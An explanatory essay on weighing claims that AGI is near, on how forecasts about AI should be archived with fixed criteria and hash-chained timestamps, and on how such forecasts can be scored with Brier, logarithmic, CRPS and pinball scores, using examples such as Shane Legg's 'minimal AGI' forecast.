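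People use a broader version of the argument against fears about AI. As algon33 describes it in *The doomers were right*, people once warned that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work, yet the world thrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. But power looms did put most of Britain's handloom weavers out of work, so the warning about textile workers was partly right. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) suggests that so many predictions of technological doom must have a common cause, but adds that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each one separately.

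### False alarms in numbers

Suppose "near" means within ten years, and someone gives AGI a 20% chance of being near. Then a prominent researcher announces that it is. If *P* is the original belief, *a* is the chance of hearing such a claim when AGI is near, and *b* is the chance of hearing it when AGI is far, the new belief should be

*Pa* / (*Pa* + (1 − *P*)*b*)

This example starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near. If people would claim this 90% of the time when AGI is near and 60% of the time when it is far, hearing the claim raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If they would make the claim 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), or 20%.

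A claim that people would make whether or not it was true is no evidence that AGI is coming, but it doesn't make AGI less likely. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but its false alarms don't make a fire less likely.

A claim that AGI is near would lower the 20% only if people were more likely to make it when AGI is far than when it is near. If the chance of hearing the claim were 90% when AGI is far and 60% when it is near, belief that AGI is near would fall to 14%. This could happen if companies talked most about AGI when progress was slow and they needed money, but nobody has shown that they do.

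History gives a rough value for *b*, which depends on whose claims count. AGI was more than ten years away throughout the 60 years from 1956 to 2015. Leading researchers were predicting it fairly soon for about the first 17 of those years, or 28%. Including the futurists who became active in the 1990s raises the total to about 40 years, or 67%. If *a* is 90%, a claim from leading researchers would raise belief from 20% to 44%, while a claim from either group would raise it to only 25%. These figures are crude because they treat each period as if everyone agreed and cover only two waves of enthusiasm. Still, they suggest that someone who dismisses all AGI claims because futurists kept making them ignores some useful evidence.

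### Does the long wait make AGI unlikely?

The failure to build AGI so far is also evidence, separate from anything people predicted. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* estimates how strong this evidence is. It defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more than a person would be paid.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple starting point. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. If every year since 1956 counts as an attempt, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But it also implies, absurdly, that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

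Davidson therefore let the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version of his method, the chance after *n* failures is

1/(*N* + *n*)

The table uses this formula to compare the chance of AGI over 16 years for someone who has seen no failures and someone who has seen 64.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance over 16 years, with no failures yet | Chance over 16 years, after 64 failures |
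|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central choice) | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The long wait for AGI should greatly change the view of someone who expected it almost immediately, as some of the field's founders did, but hardly affect someone who always expected it to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036, and that anyone who puts the chance well below 5% must have a reason other than that failure.

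The assumed first-year chance of success also affects how much past failures should raise the belief that AGI is impossible. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* considers someone who starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. By 2020, that belief should exceed 90%. With a first-year chance of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, it should rise only to about 29%.

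In another discussion, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a critic called the method "useless" because AGI research has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. A defender replied that Davidson had tested more realistic versions and that the result depends mostly on the probability assigned to the first year and the past cases used to set it. This answers the mathematical complaint, but it also means that the method can be no better than the choice of past cases.

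Repeated postponements are also weaker evidence against a forecast than they look. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* notes that the Metaculus date for AGI slipped from 2030 to 2033 within a year, and treats repeated delays as a reason to rethink a forecast from the beginning, not as proof that it is wrong. Suppose AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Until it arrived, a forecaster who knew this would say every year that it had a 50% chance of arriving within the next 20 years. This explanation for the delays becomes less plausible as the wait grows, because the chance of waiting 60 years without success would be only one in eight.

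### Which past cases should count?

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to set a starting probability for a new case. AGI belongs to several reference classes, which lead to very different starting probabilities.

| Reference class | Record | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of human-level AI | All 15 that had come due by 2012 had failed | 6%, by Laplace's rule |
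| Long-range predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | 171 of the 389 that graders could settle were right | 44% |
| Technologies with a long measured trend | The trend usually continued, among technologies already known to be improving | High for the trend, but no figure for AGI |

Choosing between 6% and 44% matters more than deciding how much weight to give a new announcement. If people are 1.5 times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, as in the 90% and 60% example, the announcement raises 6% to about 9% and 44% to about 54%.

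None of the three comparisons is clearly right. Failed AI forecasts are about the right subject, but many of the forecasters knew or influenced one another. The novelists' predictions were more varied, but many were far less ambitious than AGI. A measured trend is the best guide to next year's test scores, but someone still has to show that higher scores lead to AGI.

Davidson looked at how long difficult projects take rather than at forecasters' records. His most relevant reference class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, though a list of successes makes such projects look easier than they are. From this class, he estimated the chance of success in the first year of effort at between 1/300 and 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any year,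 provided better data but were less like AGI. He thought all these arguments were fairly weak. Reviewers suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheaply turning lead into gold, and flying to the Moon, of which people have achieved only the last.

The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. With Davidson's central assumptions, counting calendar years gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting researchers' years of work gives 8%, and counting increases in computing power gives 15%. The last figure is the highest because computing power was growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain many more "attempts" than a typical period of the same length. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become, so for someone who has watched AI since 2020, these numbers are a starting point rather than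 a forecast.

### Critics of AGI as a promise

Some critics object less to the forecasts than to how companies use them. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI an example of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilization at some distant or vague date. Such a promise is "nearly impossible to verify in the present", whereas ordinary hype is about a particular product and soon leads to disappointment. Supporters can say AGI is close enough to need money now, but too far away for anyone to blame them for its absence. A broad promise also survives failure better than a narrow one because its supporters can change what it means.

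Some of Belsunces Gonçalves's examples fit his argument well. In September 2024, Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to five, that could be any time from 2030 to 2038. But he also cites a 2011 forecast by Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, who gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That forecast has a probability and a date, so people can grade it in two years if they agree on a definition of AGI. On its own, it won't reveal much about Legg's skill, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not AGI arrives by then.

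A larger weakness is that his paper makes a theoretical argument from selected statements, so it can't show how often AGI claims are too vague to check. He also goes from saying that researchers dispute whether AGI is feasible to saying that it isn't feasible, without giving technical evidence.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". It says companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment and make their success seem inevitable, while governments use it as an excuse not to deal with harm that AI is already causing. For example, it reports that Eric Schmidt dismissed concerns about the climate costs of data centers by arguing that AI had a better chance of solving climate change than people.

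This is a serious objection to basing policy on a promise. But if companies would promise AGI whether or not it was near, *a* and *b* are equal and belief should stay at 20%. Showing who benefits from a claim can remove a reason to believe it, but can't show that it's false.

The institute's own claims need the same scrutiny. It writes that AI companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", but the industry predictions it cites give longer timelines, such as "as little as two years" or, in Musk's April 2024 guess, until about the end of 2025. It also says everyone now considers the Strategic Computing Initiative a failure, but the programme had mixed results and helped lay the foundations for self-driving cars.

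### The 2025 AAAI report

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, has provided some of the most widely quoted evidence that researchers doubt the hype. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) says a panel of 24 experienced researchers produced the association's report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and also collected 475 survey responses.

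In the survey for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter Brooks chaired, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. But only 36% of respondents, about 171 people, chose to answer this part, so the 79% represents about 135 people. Those most annoyed by hype may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents were also not asked whether the public expected too much or too little, though the chapter interprets their answers to mean too much.

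The chapter also makes an error in its results. It reports that 59% wanted a repository of AI predictions that people would check regularly, but the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%.

The chapter's history is weaker than its survey. It states that AI hype has followed Gartner's curve, which did badly when researchers tested it. It also states that all hype bubbles burst because hype is by definition "beyond reality", but that definition doesn't help anyone tell hype from a justified claim beforehand. The chapter includes a useful comparison from a book by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who liken using one word for all kinds of AI to using "vehicle" for both bicycles and nuclear submarines. The comparison is a warning against exaggerated promises, but it applies equally to skeptics who treat the failure of expert systems as evidence against language models.

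The AI Now Institute cites two other results from the survey. About 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% thought that neural networks were insufficient. These results are better evidence than the answers about perception because they concern the technology itself. But respondents were judging particular methods, and they could be right about those even if another method produces AGI. They also answered before AI's major mathematical results of 2026.

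AAAI (2025) also describes a bias in the other direction. After several AI winters, researchers learned to leave speculation about the future to philosophers and others. The report adds that some ideas no longer seem futuristic, such as guiding an AI system's behavior with instructions in plain English, which most researchers would have laughed at five years earlier. If experience has made researchers reluctant to predict AGI, their silence is only weak evidence that AGI is far away.

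### Claims that do come due

Many claims about the path to AGI are not hard to check, though claims about AGI itself may be. For example, *AI #45*, a newsletter, quotes a forecaster who pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had lost a bet that revenue from GPT language models would stay below $1 billion. The forecaster had expected more revenue than Hanson did, but admitted guessing too low as well.

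Since 2022, forecasts of AI test scores, mathematics and revenue have usually been too low. Claude Shannon described one possible cause in 1963. He wrote that people tend to extend the past in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially, so predictions are usually "far too conservative". He also warned that nobody can foresee sudden changes.

Discounting all forecasts of AI progress because of the failures of the 1960s would have made these recent underestimates worse. But the underestimates came mostly from surveys and tournaments, while Musk and other prominent advocates were still giving dates that were too early. It makes more sense to discount each claim according to the record of similar forecasters on similar questions than to discount all claims about AI equally. Underestimating test scores also doesn't prove that people expect AGI later than it will arrive.

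### Capability can arrive before use

A forecast can look like a false alarm when the technology works but hasn't yet changed much. Altman has said that after AGI arrives, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", but with faster growth. Belsunces Gonçalves sees this as playing down AGI's effects while promising investors large returns. But a prediction of little change is compatible with a promise of large returns if capability arrives quickly and companies take years to reorganize their work around it.

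Whether a claim about AGI is judged correct can therefore depend on the test used. Davidson's definition concerns what programs can do and at what cost. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has said the real benchmark is 10% annual growth in the world economy. At that rate the economy would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%. A system could meet Davidson's definition long before it met Nadella's benchmark, especially if laws, reluctant customers or a shortage of computing power slowed its use.

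AGI could plausibly arrive before its economic effects appear, but this lag can also become an excuse for their absence. Advocates who say AGI has arrived and the economy will catch up should say how long that will take and what will change first. If a skeptic cites slow growth as proof that AI can't do the work, they should explain why companies would already have adopted it if it could.

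## How should claims about AI be archived?

A good archivist chooses sources by a rule, keeps the exact words, decides how to judge each claim before anyone knows the outcome, and never deletes anything. Existing archives do only some of this, and several have misrecorded or misgraded claims as a result.

### Choosing whose claims to collect

The archivist first defines a population by listing all the people and outlets that count as sources. The list could include the heads and chief scientists of the ten largest AI companies, the 100 most cited AI researchers, and everyone who writes about AI in five named newspapers, whether they expect a lot from it or very little. The archivist then collects every forecast these people make in public or, if there are too many, only those in a random sample of their interviews, articles and posts.

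Without a rule for choosing claims, an archive will mostly contain famous ones, and many claims become famous because they failed. Suppose people make 1,000 claims and 300 come true. If readers remember 5% of the correct claims and 20% of the wrong ones, a collection of remembered claims will have 15 correct and 140 wrong, a success rate of about 10% instead of the true 30%. A random sample of 100 claims would give a rate between about 21% and 39% 95% of the time.

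### Saving what the person said

Next, the archivist saves the statement with enough of the surrounding text to show what it meant, and notes where it first appeared. This guards against misquotation, as in the disputed line that Life magazine attributed to Minsky. It also helps prevent dating errors. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists Simon's forecast about "any work a man can do" as a 1965 claim due in 1985, but he made it in 1960, so the listed deadline is five years too late.

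The same website marks Vinge wrong because he wrote in a 1993 essay that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. But the essay also contains his forecast for 2005–2030, which is still open. An archivist who had saved the whole essay would have had to list both forecasts.

Web pages change, so archivists should save a dated copy of the page on the day they log a claim. When Todd scored his own forecasts, he linked to a saved copy of his original article, which few forecasters do. But the article came out in March 2025 and the copy dates from February 2026, so the copy doesn't prove what the article originally said.

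Many statements contain more than one claim. In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said that the singularity would happen in the next 30 years and that computers would beat people on IQ tests within one year. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has a single entry for this, due in 2018 and now closed, although the singularity claim is not due until 2047. Son's statement needs two entries, linked so that a later scorer knows they came from the same remark.

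Each entry should record the speaker's own definition, probability and deadline, with a blank for any the speaker didn't give. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives this prediction a deadline of 2021, which Ng never mentioned.

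An archive should also record the odds of any bet. The only success that AI Forecast Ledger lists is Yudkowsky's bet against another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. People can sensibly bet on something they consider unlikely if the odds are good enough, so winning a bet doesn't show that the winner expected to win.

Finally, the archivist notes the speaker's interests, such as an employer, investments or a book to sell, whether the speaker is a critic or a company executive. These interests shouldn't affect the grade, but recording them lets readers check later whether people with a stake were less accurate.

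### Writing the criteria early

The archivist should write the resolution criteria when logging the claim and, if possible, ask the speaker whether the criteria are fair. This keeps the definition from changing later, which is a particular danger with AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning "has slipped". In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement specified a definition or a test. Someone who waited until then to write criteria for an old forecast of "AGI by 2026" could have made it true or false by choosing a definition.

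AI Forecast Ledger's entry on Hinton shows the risk of choosing grading criteria after a forecast's deadline. The website added his 2016 forecast in June 2026, five years after its deadline, and graded it on demand for radiologists instead of on how well software read scans. Two language models checked the verdict and agreed with it, but that doesn't show that the criterion matches what Hinton said. The website labels his quotation as not checked by the models.

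By September, AI Forecast Ledger had changed its main measurement for Hinton's forecast to a projection that the supply of American radiologists would grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055. A projection for those years can't show what had happened by 2021.

In 2012 the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marked this false partly because the number of doctors had grown, though the forecast was about their tasks.

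Archivists who cover old claims must write some of the criteria for judging them after the outcomes are known. They can reduce the resulting bias by giving two people the quotation without the outcome and asking each to write criteria independently. This won't work well for famous claims, because most people who know the subject also know what happened.

### Logging changes and proving dates

When people revise their forecasts, an archivist should add the new version without erasing the old one. AI Forecast Ledger lists a 2025 forecast by Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, or 2030–2035. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has since shortened this to two to three years, or about 2028–2029. The ranges don't overlap. If AGI arrives in 2029, the newer forecast will be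 right and the older one too late, so anyone who keeps only one will misjudge him.

The AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks 56 predictions by three people, archives one revised forecast well by keeping the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expected AI to manage software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she raised this to more than 100 hours.

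Archivists also change their records. AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 claims on August 15, 2026, and 11 on September 4. The claim "Agents earn revenue" was gone, and two others had moved from "pending" to "on track". Each entry has its own dated history, which is useful, but that history disappears if someone removes the entry. A withdrawn claim should stay on the list with the reason for its withdrawal.

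Even with a complete log, readers have to trust that the archivist didn't backdate a record written after the event. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, makes this easy to check. A common method, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. For the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", they begin with d7a8fbb3, and adding a period at the end changes that to ef537f25. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

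An archivist can use a hash to prove a date in three steps:

1. Save the record as a file and calculate its hash.
2. Publish the hash somewhere that the archivist can't backdate, such as a printed newspaper, an independent timestamping service or a public blockchain (a list of entries that many separate computers store).
3. Release the file, immediately or years later, so that anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

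A forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash of a file and release the file later. If the released file produces the same hash, it existed in exactly that form by the date the hash was published. The file can stay private until its release, which helps if publishing the forecast might influence the outcome.

A hash doesn't show that a quotation is accurate. It also doesn't stop someone from stamping two opposite forecasts and releasing only the one that comes true. To prevent this, the archivist can number the records and include the previous hash in each new one:

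hash of record *n* = H(record *n* + hash of record *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining the two texts. Changing or removing one record changes every later hash, and a gap in the numbering shows that a record is missing. Older functions such as SHA-1 are no longer secure, so an archive meant to last for decades should stamp its records again with a newer function before the current one weakens.

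### How existing archives compare

In 2002 the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, started Long Bets, a website where people make predictions under their own names and explain their reasons. Anyone who disagrees can challenge them to a bet, with the winnings going to charity. In the best-known bet about AI, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against Kurzweil's 2029 forecast about the Turing test. The two agreed on rules for the test, which Kurzweil's forecast lacks elsewhere. Three judges would each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece.

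| Archive | What it admits | Who grades | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Bets | Named people's predictions at least two years ahead | The foundation, under terms the bettors accepted | People who won't take part |
| Metaculus | Questions with written criteria, and users' probabilities | The website's staff | Most statements made elsewhere |
| AI Forecast Ledger | "The loudest public predictions about AI" | The website, with two language models as checkers | Less prominent claims |
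| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Failed and open forecasts | The website | Forecasts that came true |
| AI Prophecy Index | Predictions by Carl Shulman, Aschenbrenner and Cotra | The website, with help from AI | Everyone else, including prominent skeptics |
| State of AI Report | Its own forecasts for the coming year | Its authors | Long-range forecasts and other people's |

Metaculus and Long Bets are the best at deciding in advance how a claim will be judged. But people who volunteer to be scored probably choose their words more carefully than people who don't, so these websites can't show how reliable public claims about AI are in general.

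AI Forecast Ledger covers public claims and links to saved copies of its evidence. It had settled five of its 12 claims by mid-August, but because it selects the most prominent predictions, those five are weak evidence about AI forecasts as a whole.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has only two statuses, "Closed (falsified)" and "Open". Its entry on DeepMind cofounder *Shane Legg* lists 2018 as the predicted arrival date in his 2011 forecast, and the forecast is marked closed because 2018 passed. But the quotation in that entry gives 2025 as the most likely year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a 2009 blog post, Legg was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. If he split the other 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave only a 5% chance to a date before 2018. The archive therefore marks him wrong because something he thought unlikely didn't happen.

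The AI Prophecy Index judged Aschenbrenner's $100 billion revenue forecast too generously. His forecast was about a single company, but the index paraphrased it as "major tech companies" and confirmed it by adding up the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Printing his exact words beside the paraphrase would have made the change obvious.

The State of AI Report has the most complete record, because it grades every forecast it publishes and never edits the wording. The forecasters choose the questions and grade themselves, though they publish a reason for each verdict. Of the 69 grades, 13 are partial, which leaves plenty of room for judgment. The success rate would be 48% if all the partial grades counted as misses and 67% if they all counted as hits.

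### A complete record for one open claim

On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and gave 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). This claim is easier to archive than most because it includes a probability and a deadline, and Legg has explained what he means by "Minimal AGI".

Shane Legg explained "minimal AGI" in a December 2025 podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, the term means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover everything the human mind can do, including developing new scientific theories. Legg also proposed a test in which the system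 would have to pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

Legg also helped write a more detailed plan for measuring progress, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. It describes a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties, and another in the 99th percentile on all ten, without calling either minimal AGI.

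The record should also include Legg's interests. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg is a director and the managing editor of the institute, a new platform for essays on AGI. The institute states that its essays are not Google's official view, so the record should treat the forecast as Legg's own.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Shane Legg, cofounder and Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind |
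| Date of claim | November 25, 2026 |
| Claim | "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028 |
| Probability | 65%, provisional |
| Source | Secondhand, from Digg. The wording stays "unconfirmed" until the archivist attaches Legg's own statement |
| Speaker's definition | An artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (summary of his December 2025 interview) |
| Deadline | December 31, 2027 |
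| Conditions | None reported |
| Interests | Works for a company that builds advanced AI and helps run its platform for essays on AGI |
| Earlier forecasts | 2009: most likely 2025, average 2028. 2011: 50% by 2028. 2023: around 2028. December 2025: 50% by 2028 |
| Resolution criteria | By the deadline, one AI system exists that (a) at least matches the median adult on each of the ten faculties, and (b) goes through a three-month search in which outside experts find no ordinary mental task that most people can do and it can't. The tests may finish as late as June 30, 2028 |
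| Graders | Three people with no financial interest in AI companies and no public forecast of AGI. The majority decides |
| Status | Open |
| Change log | December 5, 2026: record created |

The archivist, not Legg, wrote these criteria, so the next step is to send them to Legg and record his reply. The tests need extra time because a three-month search of a system that appeared in December 2027 would run into 2028.

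The archive should also take care when listing earlier forecasts. The summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, omits the word "minimal" before "AGI". Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, an AI-generated profile, says that in 2009 Legg gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. But in his 2009 post, 2028 was the average of his possible dates. A few very late dates pull an average upward, so his even-odds date was probably a year or so earlier. His 2011 forecast was about "human level AI", which the archive shouldn't treat as the same as "minimal AGI" unless he confirms it. Otherwise, his forecast could seem unchanged since 2009 even if he had switched to an easier target.

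### Where two graders could disagree

Suppose that in December 2027 a company's system beats the median adult on nine of the ten faculties but is still bad at learning new skills. Under the criteria in the record, Legg's forecast would fail. A grader might instead use *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares AI with a well-educated adult and gives ten cognitive components equal weight. A system with full marks on nine components and none on the tenth would score 90%, and that grader might consider this close enough.

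Another grader could object that the criteria are too strict. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The actual share would be larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but most people would still fail. Legg's definition concerns tasks that most people can do, and a system might manage those with a below-average score on some faculty.

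Graders could also disagree about what counts as the system. AGI Society reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments. It scored 62.7% with the test organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, which favors the higher score. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

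A grader also must not combine the achievements of several systems. OpenAI used Astra to check its solution to the fluid flow problem, but the solution came from a more capable internal model. The record therefore requires one system to pass everything. The system can be unreleased, as long as outsiders can confirm that it existed by the deadline.

Neither Legg nor his critics should decide whether his forecast came true, though some graders might be tempted to defer to him because he chose the term. Constantin reports that Legg said in September 2026 that it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved. But the essay he coauthored to launch the DeepMind Institute defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That sounds more like his "full AGI", so we can't tell from his remark whether he thought minimal AGI had arrived.

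The archivist can find many of these disagreements early by asking the three graders to apply the criteria separately to an existing system, such as Astra. If they reach different verdicts from the same facts, the archivist should clarify the criteria before the outcome is known and log the change.

### Vague, conditional and self-defeating claims

An archivist should keep vague claims but mark them as impossible to grade. Without them, someone who made one clear forecast and 20 vague ones would look as precise as someone who made only clear ones. Goals need a separate label, because a company's head can set a goal without predicting that the company will reach it. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marked as false a 2016 statement by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years was to surpass people at the main senses, language and general cognition.

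For a conditional claim, the record needs one test for the condition and another for the result. If someone says that AI will replace half of office jobs within five years of AGI, the five years start only when AI meets the stated definition of AGI. If the condition never occurs, the claim is void, neither right nor wrong. The archive should still count void claims, because a forecaster can avoid being wrong by attaching unlikely conditions to every claim.

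Warnings are harder to judge because they can prevent what they predict. According to the AI Prophecy Index, Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that major AGI breakthroughs would probably leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months because security at AI companies was so poor. The index also reports that the companies have since improved their security substantially. If no major breakthrough leaked, he may have been wrong about the danger, or companies may have prevented a leak by taking such warnings seriously.

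The archivist can treat "given current security" as a condition and specify at the start what improvement would void the claim, such as the companies adopting a named set of protections, as confirmed by an outside audit. Without such a rule, anyone whose prediction failed could say that the warning had prevented the harm. The archivist should also log what people did in response, although this rarely proves what would have happened without the warning.

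### People who never agreed to be scored

An archive that includes only claims people chose to submit would omit many that influence investors and governments. The head of an AI company who uses a forecast to raise money, or a critic who uses one to argue against a law, can reasonably expect people to check it. But someone answering an unexpected question in an interview may not have chosen their words carefully, and treating every remark as a formal forecast could make people less willing to give dates.

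Fame can also make old remarks seem more important than they were. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes a passage Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, as a teenager, about computers doubling their speed faster and faster until the singularity. The website lists a deadline of 2021, but the quoted passage contains no date.

A fair compromise is to log public statements that people make in their professional role, and to leave out private conversations and anything they wrote before they had that role. The archivist should tell speakers that their claims are being logged, print their replies beside the claims, and never turn a word such as "likely" into a percentage. The archive should separate results for people who accepted the criteria for judging their claims from results for people who didn't, because only the first group had a chance to object before the outcome was known.

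## How should archived claims be scored?

Forecasts given as probabilities, as dates or in words such as "likely" each need a different scoring method, and so do forecasts that aren't due yet. The scorer should publish the methods before grading any claims, because the choice of method can change which forecasters score best.

### Probabilities

The Brier score squares the gap between a probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score uses only the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

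Logarithmic score = −ln *p*

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. The two scores penalize confident mistakes differently, as the 2022 tournament's forecasts of AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad show.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 3.77 |
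| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The superforecasters did only slightly worse than the experts on the Brier score. The logarithmic score shows a clearer difference, because the experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is "strictly proper", meaning that it rewards honesty. But *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose one of ten events happens. Carla gave each event a 1% chance, and David gave each a 30% chance. Carla has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.13), but David has the better logarithmic score (0.44 against 0.47), because Carla was almost certain that the one event that happened wouldn't happen.

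*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score. An archive should report it beside the Brier score and set a minimum probability in advance, for example by treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1%. Otherwise a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens would give the forecaster an infinitely bad average.

### Numbers and dates

A forecaster who gives a range of dates is really making many forecasts at once. For every date *x*, the range implies a probability *F*(*x*) that the event will have happened by then. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) squares the error at each date and adds up the squares:

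CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *y* is the date of the event, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the event has happened by date *x* and 0 if it hasn't. The result is in years, and lower is better. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives an equivalent formula that is easier to use by hand. The score is the average distance between the forecast dates and the actual date, minus half the average distance between two dates drawn at random from the forecast.

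For example, suppose an event happens in 2030. Erin gave equal chances to 2029, 2031 and 2033. Her dates are 1.67 years from the outcome on average, and two random draws from them are 1.78 years apart on average, so her score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. Frank was certain of 2031. His score is 1, because the CRPS of a single date is its distance from the outcome. Erin did better by admitting she was unsure. If the event had happened in 2031, Frank would have scored a perfect 0 and Erin 0.44.

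Many forecasters give only a few points in the range. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each published three dates for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. A scorer can use the "pinball" score for forecasts like these. If the event comes after a stated date, the penalty is the delay multiplied by the probability the forecaster gave of it happening by that date. If the event comes earlier, the penalty is how early it came multiplied by one minus that probability. The table averages the penalties for two invented outcomes.

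| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Score if it arrives in January 2029 | Score if it arrives in January 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Lifland's middle date is slightly closer to January 2029 than Kokotajlo's, but if the Automated Coder arrived then, Lifland's score would be five times as bad because his range extends to 2070. His wide range would help him if the Automated Coder took until 2040.

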